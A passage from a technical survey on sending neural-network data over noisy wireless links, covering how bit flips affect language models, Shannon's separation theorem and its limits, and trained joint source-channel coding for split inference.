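In both formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2. Flipping it multiplies the number by 2^128 in bfloat16 and by 65,536 in float16, with two exceptions. Zero becomes 2, and a number from 1 up to 2 becomes infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which a receiver can easily detect. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number and does much less harm, because the error is never larger than the original number.

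Small errors in every value do far less damage than one enormous error. GPUs that share a language model exchange partial results at every layer. *ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces this traffic by sending the results as 4-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, which introduces a rounding error at every exchange. With a correction that stops the errors from building up, average accuracy over seven tests stayed within 0.4 points of 16-bit accuracy for one 8-billion-weight model and within 1.7 points for another. These errors come from rounding, not flipped bits, and the gap between neighbouring 4-bit levels limits their size.

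The form in which data is sent also determines how many bits are exposed to channel errors. Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, represents each token with 3,072 numbers in each of its 32 layers. It also keeps a key-value cache, which stores two sets of 3,072 numbers per token and layer so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token. The table compares four ways to send the model a 500-token prompt, assuming four characters per token and 16-bit numbers.

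| Data sent | Bits | Flips at a BER of 10^-6 | Flips in a top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16,000 | 0.016 | none |
| Token numbers | 7,500 | 0.0075 | none |
| Features from one layer | 24.6 million | 25 | 1.5 |
| Key-value cache | 1.57 billion | 1,570 | 98 |

At this BER, text would usually arrive perfect and a key-value cache would arrive with about a hundred wildly wrong numbers.

### Experiments on hardware faults

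Research on faulty hardware has measured in detail how such flips affect a language model. The three studies below imitate failing memory chips or processors by flipping bits in a model's weights, in the values it computes or in its cache. None sends data over a radio link, and their BERs are the fractions of stored or computed bits that are flipped.

In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama language models and the image classifier ResNet-50, all in bfloat16. They flipped random bits in the weights and the computed values and ran each test 100 times. The language models answered multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, lost accuracy at a BER of 10^-10 and scored no better than guessing at 10^-9. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to 10^-9, but at 10^-7 its accuracy collapsed in most runs.

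Ko and colleagues suggest that language models are more fragile because their attention and residual connections, which pass information between tokens and between layers, can carry one extreme value to the output. Size probably also contributes. Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same BER flips about 300 times as many bits.

In a further test on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Ko and colleagues restricted the flips to one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and mantissa made little difference below a BER of 10^-5, but flips in the top exponent bit did damage at far lower rates. At 10^-11 there were about 1.5 such flips per run, and 10 of the 100 runs fell to near guessing. At 10^-12 there were 0.15 per run, and one run collapsed. Both results imply that about one in 15 top-exponent flips made a run collapse, although the second rests on a single case.

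Their proposed repair supports the idea that these errors are harmful because of their size. It replaces a badly damaged number with a typical number from the same range instead of recovering the original. With this repair, Llama-3.2-1B stayed close to its normal accuracy up to a BER of 10^-6, even though the replacements were wrong.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested when an error does the most harm by flipping a single bit per run in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, across 13 tasks. A language model reads the whole prompt, produces the first token of its answer, then adds further tokens one by one. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three models, when the flip hit a computed value in float16.

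| Task | No flip | While reading the prompt | At the first token | At a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, multiple-choice science | 76.3% | 75.7% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| HumanEval, programming | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

Generating the first token was the stage most sensitive to bit flips in all four tasks. In a yes/no test, that token is usually the answer, so later flips change nothing. In the mathematics test, flips at most later steps did no harm, but in one worked example, flips at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang, Di and Li suspect that these steps produced tokens the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in the calculation.

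The average losses are small because most flips are harmless. On BoolQ, flipping the top exponent bit while Phi-3.5-mini read the prompt cut accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%, about what a model would score by always answering yes. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. Huang, Di and Li measured the same loss for random flips at this stage, so the top exponent bit seems to account for nearly all of it. Accuracy with flips in the other bit positions ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%. They don't explain why the upper end is higher than the score without any fault, so differences of a few points between these positions mean little.

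They also found that models recovered best with integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Half of bfloat16's bits are exponent bits, compared with a quarter of float32's, so a single random flip is more likely to hit an exponent bit in bfloat16. On a link with a fixed BER, the two formats should do about equally badly, because both send eight exponent bits per number and float32's extra bits are harmless. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and its worst flip changes a value by half the range.

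Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on the ARC test by 0.2 to 0.8 points on average, less than flips in the weights did. The effect varied widely between layers. Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.5% with the flip in layer 8 and 73.3% with it in layer 9. Huang, Di and Li found no simple rule for which layers are sensitive, so protecting only part of a cache would require testing each model.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, looked at how the answers went wrong. They flipped bits in the weights of several models at BERs from 10^-12 to 10^-4, gave the models competition mathematics and programming problems, and sorted the bad answers into four types:

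- Logical corruption: fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Language drift: readable text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Premature termination: an answer that stops before it is complete.
- Token corruption: repeated or malformed tokens that don't form language.

In mathematics, logical corruption was the most common failure at low BERs. Language drift and premature endings appeared as the BER rose, and token corruption was most common at the highest rates. In programming, logical corruption was the most common failure up to a BER of 10^-9, above which every bad answer was malformed text.

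At the lowest error rate, an 8-billion-weight model has well under one flipped bit on average, so many runs had no flipped bits at all. Bit errors probably didn't cause some of the faulty reasoning at that rate, since the models make mistakes on hard problems anyway. The shift from faulty reasoning to broken text as errors accumulate is the more reliable finding, and it implies that light damage is harder to notice than heavy damage.

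### What carries over to a link

Numbers use the same formats in memory and on a link, so the same bits should matter in both. When a link carries bfloat16 features, errors in the exponent bits, especially the top one, are likely to cause most of the harm.

The BER that a model tolerates during computation doesn't carry over to feature transmission. In Ko and colleagues' run at a BER of 10^-11, Llama-3.2-1B computed about 156 billion values, which gave about 1.5 top-exponent flips. Sending one layer's features for a 500-token prompt exposes only 1.5 million values, so the same number of flips would require a BER of 10^-6, a hundred thousand times higher. A flipped weight also affects every answer until the system reloads the model, while an error in transmitted features affects one prompt.

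Error clustering after LDPC decoding also matters here. If the decoder fails on an 8,448-bit block and leaves 5% of the bits wrong, about 26 of the block's 528 numbers have a flipped top exponent bit, while the blocks around it may have no errors.

The experiments slightly favor splitting a language model before its last few layers. Huang, Di and Li found that flips in the last three or four layers did more harm than flips in earlier ones, probably because fewer layers remained to dampen the error. In ResNet-50, a later split meant fewer features and so fewer flipped bits. A language model keeps the same number of values per token in every layer, so a late split saves no transmission and gives the server fewer layers in which to recover. However, the difference was only one or two points, and none of these studies tested a split over a channel.

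The fault studies left the prompt intact, so they provide no evidence on how a model answers when the prompt contains a wrong digit or a substituted word.

### Questions about images over simulated channels

Experiments on visual question answering are closer to real communication over a link. A device sends an image, and a model at the other end answers questions about it, such as which objects are present or where they are.

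In *Object-Attribute-Relation Model Driven Adaptive Hierarchical Transmission for Multimodal Semantic Communication*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replace the image with a description of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. As the channel worsens, the sender drops the attributes first and then the relations. The sender transmits the description as signal amplitudes, so noise changes it directly. The paper compares this system with DeepJSCC, a trained network that turns an image straight into a radio signal and back, and with two conventional systems that use standard image compression and a rate-1/2 LDPC code.

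At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 4 dB, described as deep fading, all three rival systems answered fewer than 40% of questions of every type correctly. When the object-based system sent only the objects, at about 1 kilobit per second, it answered about 76% of object questions and about 25% of spatial-relation questions correctly. Accuracy on spatial relations rose to 68% once the sender added the relations. With the attributes as well, the system answered more than 90% of attribute questions correctly.

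In Li and colleagues' simulation, an image counts as lost if any block of it fails, and at 4 dB every conventionally coded image was lost. The answering model had no usable picture, so the conventional systems' low scores show how well it guesses without one. This suggests that missing images caused the low scores, whereas Li and colleagues blame distorted pixels that mislead the model. The losses also followed from the chosen setting. A rate-1/2 code with 16QAM, which carries four bits per symbol, delivers two data bits per symbol, above the theoretical limit of about 1.8 at 4 dB. A 5G base station would have switched to a slower setting and used more symbols.

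The object-based system also benefited from a written description of the scene and a sound recording, which its sender receives along with the image. In a test without channel noise, it recovered 61% of the objects from the description and sound alone, 44% from the image alone, and 83% from all three. The rival systems also sent the text and sound, but with the same code that failed for images at 4 dB. They could have protected a short piece of text much more strongly while sending almost no extra data.

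Ni, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Semantic Communications via Large Models*, ran a similar comparison on VQAv2, a large public set of questions about photographs. They simulated a channel with Rician fading, in which a steady direct signal arrives along with weaker reflections. The conventional system's answers improved up to an SNR of 6 dB and then stayed the same, because the image and question arrived well enough that the link no longer affected the answers. The trained system that Ni and colleagues propose had its largest advantage at low SNR. Any lead it kept above 6 dB must come from differences between the answering models. The 6 dB threshold is specific to the code and modulation in that simulation.

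In *Scene Understanding Enabled Semantic Communication with Open Channel Coding*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) described 400 aerial city photographs as lists of objects and relations, converted the text into BERT token numbers, and mapped the bits directly onto radio symbols. At a strong 18 dB, the answers included 64% of the correct object categories, 33% of the counts, 32% of the locations and 14% of the relations. Replacing the answering model with any of three others changed these figures little, so the main limit at this signal strength seems to have been the description of the scene.

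Their system used 4,160 symbols per image, compared with about 16 million for JPEG with an LDPC code. In Rayleigh fading, where no steady direct signal exists, JPEG did surprisingly well on category and count questions at 0 to 3 dB for such a poor channel, possibly because a model can name the usual contents of a city photograph, such as cars and buildings, without a readable picture. A control run with no image would show how much of any score comes from guessing, and would also help in interpreting Li and colleagues' results.

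Xiang and colleagues also used a language model to correct the received text before the answering step, so their results don't isolate the effect of a wrong token. Another system they compared against, the trained text system DeepSC, scored close to zero on similarity to the original text at every SNR from 0 to 18 dB. Since a better channel didn't help, noise can't have been the main cause. Xiang and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepSC generalising poorly beyond European Parliament speeches, on which it performs well. If DeepSC had been tested only on a noisy channel, this failure could have been mistaken for damage from bit errors.

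### Fluent wrong answers

A model given damaged input could become less certain, refuse or ask for clarification, or give a fluent wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' results show that fluent wrong answers occur when a few bits flip inside the model. Huang, Di and Li also saw a model switch from English to Chinese after a flip, which a user would at least notice.

A model's response to errors in the prompt likely depends on the type of damage. A misspelled word is a sign that the text may be corrupted, but a changed digit gives no such sign. If a request to calculate a dose for a 50 kg patient arrives with "10 kg", the model can reason perfectly and answer with full confidence, because it has received a valid question with a different correct answer. Its confidence therefore can't be used to detect the error.

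A language model that repairs the text can make this worse. Panebianco and colleagues warn that such a model may write fluent sentences with altered quantities or missing negations, and they suggest that in safety-critical uses the receiver should signal uncertainty instead. They did not count how often harmful repairs occurred. Repair also removes odd spellings that might have helped the answering model detect the error.

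None of these studies reports how the model's confidence changed or how often it declined to answer. Some of the scoring methods couldn't have shown this. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the four options always records a choice, even from a model that would have refused in conversation. A simple experiment would be to ask the same questions with intact and damaged prompts, and record the probability the model gives its answer, how often it asks for clarification, and how often it gives a wrong answer with high probability and without asking for clarification.

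Running the model twice would not reveal a corrupted prompt. Huang, Di and Li propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which caught 82% of the harmful faults they injected and made the first token 3.4% slower. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cached prompt, so both attempts used the same wrong context and produced the same wrong token. A prompt corrupted in transmission would cause the same problem, so the receiver can find the error only by checking the data itself.

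## When exact delivery costs nothing: the separation theorem and its limits

In 1948 Shannon proved that, under ideal conditions, no system can do better than one that compresses its data well and then delivers the compressed bits exactly, even if the other system tolerates errors. The case for tolerating errors therefore depends on how far real links fall short of those conditions.

### The separation theorem

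The separation theorem compares the number of bits the receiver needs with the number the channel can carry. Both are defined in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits of information that B gives about A.

The capacity C of a channel is the largest number of bits per use that a code can deliver with an error probability as close to zero as the designer likes. If the sender transmits a symbol X and the receiver gets a noisy version Y, then

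C = max I(X; Y)

where the maximum is over how often the sender uses each possible symbol. For a radio channel with Gaussian noise, C is log2(1 + SNR) bits per symbol, with the SNR as a plain ratio, or about 3.5 bits at 10 dB.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per sample that keeps the average damage at or below D. For a distortion measure d and a sample S that comes out at the receiver as Ŝ,

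R(D) = min I(S; Ŝ), with the average of d(S, Ŝ) at most D

where the minimum is over all ways of turning S into Ŝ.

Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out the theorem for a source and a channel whose statistics stay the same from one symbol to the next. A sender can transmit k samples over n channel uses with average distortion D if

k × R(D) < n × C

and can do so with a compressor that ignores the channel and a channel code that ignores the data. If k × R(D) is greater than n × C, no system can reach D. This limit applies equally to trained neural codes and to analogue signals.

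The samples don't have to arrive unchanged. The channel code delivers the compressed bits exactly, but the compressor may already have discarded most of the original data. Distortion can be measured as squared error, or as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Several recent papers extend the separation theorem to measures of meaning. *A Copula-based Semantics-Structure Minimization Framework for QoS Guaranteed Wireless Communications* (2025) proves it for a measure of structural damage to images, and *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) proves it for measures based on the receiver's decisions.

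The theorem requires the distortion to be an average over samples. Classification accuracy meets this requirement if each sample is a whole image, but the theorem's "long block" is then a long series of images that the sender encodes together. Treating each pixel as a sample doesn't work, because a label error can't be expressed as a sum of separate pixel penalties.

### Sending less and tolerating wrong bits

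Claims for semantic communication often combine two savings. One comes from sending less data, because the task doesn't need all of it, and the other from accepting some bit errors, so that the link needs less error protection.

Naming one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, takes at most 10 bits, while the compressed photograph from the first section takes 800,000. At capacity and an SNR of 10 dB, the category needs 3 symbols and the photograph about 231,000. A conventional link can save these symbols by delivering the 10 bits exactly and checking them with a CRC. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) makes the same point formally. A measure that treats wordings with the same logical consequences as equivalent can lower the source rate, and an ordinary channel code can then carry the bits. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues also note that an application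 can do this kind of compression without changing the network.

In the theorem's ideal case, tolerating wrong bits saves nothing beyond what sending less information already saves. When a system trained for a task beats JPEG with an LDPC code, some or all of its lead may come from sending less information rather than from tolerating wrong bits. A later section covers how to separate the two effects.

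### A channel that flips 5% of its bits

A simple example shows why the two savings are easy to confuse. The source produces fair coin flips, which no lossless compressor can shorten, and the channel flips 5% of the bits it carries, at random. Its capacity is 1 − h(0.05), where

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. Since h(0.05) is 0.286, the channel carries 0.714 bits per use, and exact delivery of every coin flip takes at least 1/0.714, or about 1.40, uses per flip.

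If the receiver accepts 5% errors, the sender can skip coding and use the channel once per flip. No system can reach that error rate with fewer channel uses, because R(0.05) is 1 − h(0.05), which is also the capacity. Shannon pointed this out in 1959.

The drop from 1.40 uses to 1.00 comes from accepting errors in the result, whether or not the channel causes them, so separate coding achieves it too. For 10,000 flips, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of roughly 2^7,140 patterns. The compressor picks a pattern that matches about 95% of the flips and passes on its number in the list, which takes about 7,140 bits. The channel code expands those to about 10,000 bits, from which the receiver recovers the number exactly. The receiver ends up with about 5% of the flips wrong, as it would without coding, but the compressor has introduced all the errors.

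The table makes the same comparison at other error rates. Without coding, a sender that can accept more than 5% errors saves channel uses by skipping some flips and leaving the receiver to guess them. At 10%, it can skip one flip in nine.

| Wrong flips accepted | R(D), bits per flip | Channel uses per flip, ideal separate coding | Channel uses per flip, no coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.40 | impossible |
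| 1% | 0.919 | 1.29 | impossible |
| 5% | 0.714 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Uncoded transmission is optimal only when the accepted error rate equals the channel's own. In that case it reaches the limit with no delay and almost no computing, while separate source and channel coding needs very long blocks. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues add that most practical sources and channels don't match in this way.

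### When the sender has only the image

In inference, the receiver usually needs something that the sender can't observe directly. A camera has an image S, and the server needs the label T. Indirect rate-distortion theory covers this case. With T̂ as the receiver's answer, the smallest rate is

R(D) = min I(S; T̂), with the average of d(T, T̂) at most D

where the minimum is over all ways of producing T̂ from the image alone. The rate depends on the image, which the encoder has to work from, and the distortion depends on the hidden label. Dobrushin and Tsybakov, and independently Wolf and Ziv, proved that separate coding remains optimal here.

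*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an ordinary compression problem by replacing the unknown score d(T, T̂) with its expected value given the image. For a classifier, that is the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and one image belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. Answering "class 2" instead of "class 1" raises the chance of error by 0.8 for the first image but only by 0.2 for the second. An encoder that is short of bits should therefore make its mistakes on ambiguous images.

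Enttsel and Corlay (2026), in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*, argue that earlier limits were too optimistic because they assumed that the image determines the label. In their example, the label is a fair coin flip, and the sender measures +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best guess from this measurement is wrong 15.9% of the time. If the sender knew the label, it could achieve that error rate with 0.37 bits per sample. Without the label, it needs a full bit per sample to convey its best guess, and more bits can't lower the error rate.

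They then calculated limits for the classifier actually in use. The simplest strategy runs the whole classifier on the device and compresses its answer, and a better version also considers how often each answer is wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their classifier was 99.2% accurate and both strategies came close to the limit for a known label. On ImageNet, where ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate, the better version needed substantially fewer bits than the simplest one once the designer accepted some extra errors.

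Even these stricter limits are small. The formula for a known label gives about 6.8 bits per ImageNet picture at ResNet-50's error rate, and sending the network's answer exactly takes at most 10 bits. The best trained split-inference system in the comparison used far more. Earlier work by Ivan Bajić had found that such systems used orders of magnitude more bits than the limit for a known label.

Enttsel and Corlay attribute most of the gap to limited computing on the device. The full ResNet-50 takes 45 MB in a 16-bit format, while the two split versions keep 28 MB and 12 MB on the device. A crude scheme that ran the full network on the device and merged the rarest answers into one came much closer to the limits. This supports their explanation, but they didn't vary the size of the device's network with everything else fixed, so poor training of the split systems could also contribute to the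 gap.

### The cost of several or unknown tasks

If a server later needs to know where the dog is in the picture, a 10-bit label is not enough. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, show that the required rate depends on the full list of tasks, the errors each one allows and the data available to the encoder. Each new task adds a constraint to the minimisation that determines this rate, so it can raise the rate but never lower it.

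In one of their examples, each sample has a class (0, 1 or 2) and a sign. The first task is to name the class with at most 35% errors, which takes about 0.30 bits per sample by the standard formula. The second task is to predict a noisy label with at most 49.9% errors. The best prediction of that label is the class, which is wrong 45% of the time. Meeting both limits takes 0.635 bits per sample if the encoder has the class and the sign, but 0.819 if it has only the class.

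The sign shows which mistakes do less harm. In classes 0 and 1, wrongly answering "2" raises the second task's error probability by 0.05 when the sign is negative and by 0.60 when it is positive. An encoder without the sign can't favor the less harmful mistakes. This matters for split inference because a network's features can be enough for the best answer to every task and still require 29% more bits once the designer accepts some errors.

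Furutanpey and Bunte also tested trained image compressors on ImageNet pictures with 30 broad categories and 240 narrow ones. They allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 points on the broad categories and 5 on the narrow ones. A compressor trained only for the broad categories used 0.198 bits per pixel, or about 9,900 bits per picture. One trained for both used 0.267, or about 13,400 bits, and met both limits on the test pictures. The first compressor missed both limits, even the one for the broad categories, so the 35% difference in size doesn't isolate the extra bits needed for the second task.

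A compressor trained for one task sometimes happens to keep the information another task needs. On CIFAR-100, compressors trained to preserve a network's scores for 20 broad classes also kept enough detail for a newly trained classifier to tell the 100 narrow classes apart. The classifier did about as well as with compressors trained to preserve all the features, and the files were smaller. On indoor scenes, however, the regions the decoder marked as objects overlapped the true ones by less than 1% when the compressor was trained only to preserve depth, although it met a loose limit on one score for labelling objects.

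A designer who doesn't know the tasks has to keep everything any of them might need, which again means sending a faithful picture. Enttsel and Corlay cite the JPEG AI standard as an example of this approach. A multimodal model that answers whatever its users ask is close to this case, so a link to one can leave out much less data than a link to a fixed classifier can. This holds for both separate and joint coding, but a joint code trained for one task builds the choice of what to keep into the radio signal.

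### Short blocks

The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely long blocks, but real blocks are finite. A channel sometimes adds more noise than average, and some data is harder to compress than average. These variations average out over a long block, but a short block needs spare capacity to cover them.

Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, calculated how much. If the probability of missing the distortion target is ε, the best joint code needs a margin of about

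nC − kR(D) ≈ √(nV + kW) × Q⁻¹(ε)

where V is the variance of the information that one channel use delivers and W the variance of the bits that one sample needs. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of ε in the tail of a bell curve, about 2.33 for 1%. Separate coding needs

nC − kR(D) ≈ √(nV) × Q⁻¹(a) + √(kW) × Q⁻¹(b)

where a and b are the failure probabilities of the channel code and the compressor, and a + b = ε. With a joint code, a quiet spell on the channel can make up for data that is hard to compress. With separate coding, a fixed number of bits passes between the two stages, so each stage needs its own margin.

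The following results come from substituting one of Kostina and Verdú's cases into these formulas and ignoring smaller terms. The source produces a 1 with probability 11%, the channel flips 11% of bits, and the receiver must recover every source bit with 99% probability. In the limit of long blocks, each channel use could carry one source bit.

| Channel uses | Source bits, best joint code | Source bits, best separate codes | Advantage of joint coding |
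|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 813 | 716 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 9,392 | 9,054 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 98,079 | 96,981 | 1% |

A 14% advantage is useful, but it disappears quickly at the sizes images require. For fair coin flips, W is zero, the two formulas agree, and joint coding gains almost nothing at any length. The practical gap may also be smaller because separate systems can let the compressed length vary from file to file, which these fixed-size formulas don't allow.

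When a task needs very few bits, blocks are short and the penalty is large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Over the channel that flips 5% of bits, delivering a 10-bit label with a 1% failure rate takes closer to 30 channel uses than the 14 that capacity suggests, but this is still far fewer than sending the picture would take.

Feedback can remove the need for long blocks, even though it doesn't raise the capacity of a channel with no memory. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues describe a scheme in which the sender transmits a number as a signal amplitude, learns exactly what the receiver got, and then transmits the receiver's remaining error, scaled up to full power. Each further transmission divides the squared error by 1 + SNR, or by 11 at 10 dB, and the result matches the theoretical limit. But the scheme needs perfect feedback after every symbol, whereas 5G's HARQ reports only whether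 a block passed its check.

### A channel that the sender doesn't know

A separate system must choose its rate before sending, and that rate is right for only one channel quality. For a Gaussian source with one channel use per sample, sending each sample as a signal amplitude gives a mean squared error of 1/(1 + SNR) times the source's variance. This is the best possible error at every SNR, and the sender doesn't need to know the SNR to achieve it. The table compares this method with an ideal separate code designed for 10 dB.

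| Actual SNR | Error, samples sent as amplitudes | Error, separate code for 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.50 | 1.00 (decoding fails) |
| 10 dB | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The separate code fails abruptly below 10 dB (the cliff effect) and does not improve above it. Layered codes, which let a receiver decode more data on a better channel, recover part of the difference but are more complex.

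This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for joint coding, but it applies less often than the table suggests. With the channel reports and retransmissions that 5G already uses, the sender often learns the channel's condition in time to adapt. The amplitudes also no longer match the optimum exactly when the number of channel uses differs from the number of samples, as it must when the sender compresses an image. The argument is strongest for a single transmission with a tight deadline over a channel that changes faster than the receiver can report.

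### Several receivers or senders

The theorem covers one sender and one receiver. If a drone broadcasts video to three vehicles with channels at 0, 10 and 20 dB, as in the table above, sending the video as amplitudes gives each vehicle the best picture its channel allows. A separate code designed for 10 dB fails for the vehicle at 0 dB and leaves the extra capacity of the 20 dB channel unused.

Separate coding can also fall short when several devices have related data. Shannon gave an example in which two users send a bit to each other at the same time, and both receive the product of the two bits. A user whose bit is 1 reads the other's bit from the product, and a user whose bit is 0 knows that the other's is 1, because the bits are never both 0. Sending the bits uncoded therefore delivers every pair exactly, with one channel use per pair. With the probabilities Shannon chose, separate coding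 would have to carry 0.694 bits per use in each direction, and no code can carry more than 0.646 in both directions at once.

In most inference traffic, a phone sends its own data to one server, and the base station gives users different times or frequencies so their signals don't interfere. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues list networks of non-interfering links among the cases where separation remains optimal. Broadcasting and groups of sensors that transmit at once are better candidates for joint coding.

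### Quality that isn't an average

Separation can also fail when the quality measure applies to a whole block. Tian, Chen and Narayanan (2025), in *Source-Channel Separation Theorems for Distortion Perception Coding*, study the requirement that the output look statistically like the source, which matters for realistic pictures. Fair coin flips sent uncoded over the channel with 5% errors still look like fair coin flips. A separate system that must meet the same requirement over a whole block gets 9.5% of the flips wrong (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Separate coding is optimal if the sender and receiver share random numbers in advance, for instance from a common seed, or if the requirement applies only to each symbol on average.

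Some inference problems also fall outside the theorem. In their 2022 tutorial, Gündüz and colleagues describe a receiver that must decide which of two statistical hypotheses fits its own data and a remote sensor's. They measure success by how fast the probability of one type of error approaches zero as the data grows. This measure isn't an average over samples, and joint coding can do strictly better than separate coding. A classifier's accuracy over many separate images is an average, so it doesn't have this problem.

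### Limited computing at the sender

The theorem doesn't account for limits on computing power. The STM32 microcontroller mentioned earlier can't run even the 45 MB version of ResNet-50 to find the 10-bit label, and may not be able to run a good image compressor either. Compression can also take too long. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues note that the best video compressors take much longer than the 1 millisecond that 5G promised for a round trip. A joint code could compress the data and protect it from errors in one short step.

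However, a device that can't run the classifier can't find the label with either separate or joint coding. It has to send more data, but it can still keep compression separate from channel coding by computing a few features, rounding them to fixed-length numbers and passing them to the radio's channel encoder. Enttsel and Corlay also point out that pruning (removing weights) and storing weights with fewer bits can shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, so more devices can run the classifier and send only the short label. The case for joint coding then depends on whether its single step needs fewer resources on the same device than a light compressor followed by a standard code.

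## Training an encoder and decoder for the task instead of the bits

A device that can't run the whole classifier has to send more than a label. Since about 2018, researchers have handled this case mainly by putting a small neural network at each end of the link and training both until the server answers correctly despite the noise. The training, rather than the designer, determines what to send and how to protect it.

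### Putting the channel inside the network

The method starts from a network that already does the task, such as the ResNet-34 in *Deep Semantic Inference over the Air*, described earlier. When the network is cut at the second split point, the device's layers turn a 32-by-32 colour image into 65,536 features, far more than the image's 3,072 pixel values. An encoder after those layers reduces the features to 1,024 numbers. At the server, a decoder expands them back into 65,536 features, and the remaining layers turn these into a label.

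A layer with no trainable weights sits between the encoder and the decoder and simulates the channel. It scales the 1,024 numbers to a fixed average power and adds random Gaussian noise. At an SNR of 5 dB, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.56 for a signal with an average power of 1.

For each training image, the computer runs the whole chain with fresh noise and scores only the final answer. Classifiers are usually scored with the cross-entropy loss, −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.22 when q is 0.8 and 2.30 when q is 0.1. The computer then works backwards from the loss to find the gradient, which is how much the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gaussian noise doesn't block the gradient, because the server receives ẑ = z + ε, where z is the transmitted value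 and ε is the noise. Raising z by 0.01 raises ẑ by 0.01, so the gradient passes back unchanged.

This loss doesn't measure whether the features arrive intact. Because the noise changes every time, the encoder can lower the loss only by sending values from which the server still gets the right answer under typical noise. It can do this by spreading important information over several numbers, much as channel coding would, and by dropping information that doesn't affect the answer, which leaves more power for the rest.

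The added networks roughly double the computation per image, from 1.16 billion operations for the original network to about 2.3 billion for the split system. The device performs only 229 million of these, about a fifth of what it would need to run the original network, and the server does the rest.

### From pictures to tasks

The first well-known system of this kind was DeepJSCC, which Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018) introduced in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*. It maps pixel values straight to radio symbols, and its loss is the mean squared error between the original image and the received one. On photographs of 768 by 512 pixels, with one symbol for every 6 or 12 pixel values, it clearly beat JPEG with LDPC codes when the SNR and the bandwidth were low. It beat JPEG2000, a better compressor, only when the SNR was very low and the bandwidth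 was low. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues attribute its graceful degradation to the encoder placing similar images at nearby points in the signal space, so that noise turns an image into a similar one.

DeepSC did the same for text. Xie, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication Systems*, built it from Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its loss has two parts:

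loss = cross-entropy of the recovered words − λ × I(x; y)

Here I(x; y) estimates the mutual information between the transmitted symbols x and the received symbols y, and its weight λ is between 0 and 1. The second part pushes the encoder to use more of the channel's capacity. On speeches from the European Parliament, DeepSC recovered more than 90% of words once the SNR exceeded 6 dB. Above 12 dB, the general-purpose compressor Brotli with a conventional turbo code did better. In Rayleigh fading, the Brotli system scored zero at every SNR. It compressed 128 sentences together, so any uncorrected error lost all of them. Smaller groups would have made it less vulnerable to errors.

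Shao and Zhang (2019), in *BottleNet++*, applied the method to split inference and trained on classification loss. Training everything at once converged slowly, so they first trained the classifier, then inserted the encoder and decoder and trained only those, and finally adjusted all the weights together in small steps. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, their encoder replaced 8,192 features of 32 bits with 128 integers of 8 bits, a 256-fold reduction, with an accuracy loss of less than 2% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100.

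Sending fewer values shrinks the data by a factor of 64, and using fewer bits for each value shrinks it by another factor of 4. At that split, the device has already run nearly the whole network, and sending a label for 100 categories would take 7 bits, compared with 1,024 for the compressed features. The savings at earlier splits are more useful. With BottleNet++, a device running ResNet-50 had to perform 0.68 billion operations to get its features below the size of a PNG image file, compared with 1.1 billion with an earlier trained compressor that assumed an error-free link.

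### The information bottleneck

Cross-entropy rewards right answers but puts no price on what the device sends, so the designer has to fix the number of symbols by hand. Shao, Mao and Zhang (2021), in *Learning Task-Oriented Communication for Edge Inference*, add a price. They use the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. With X for the input, Y for the correct answer and Ẑ for the noisy features that the server receives, the quantity to minimise is

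L = −I(Ẑ; Y) + β × I(Ẑ; X)

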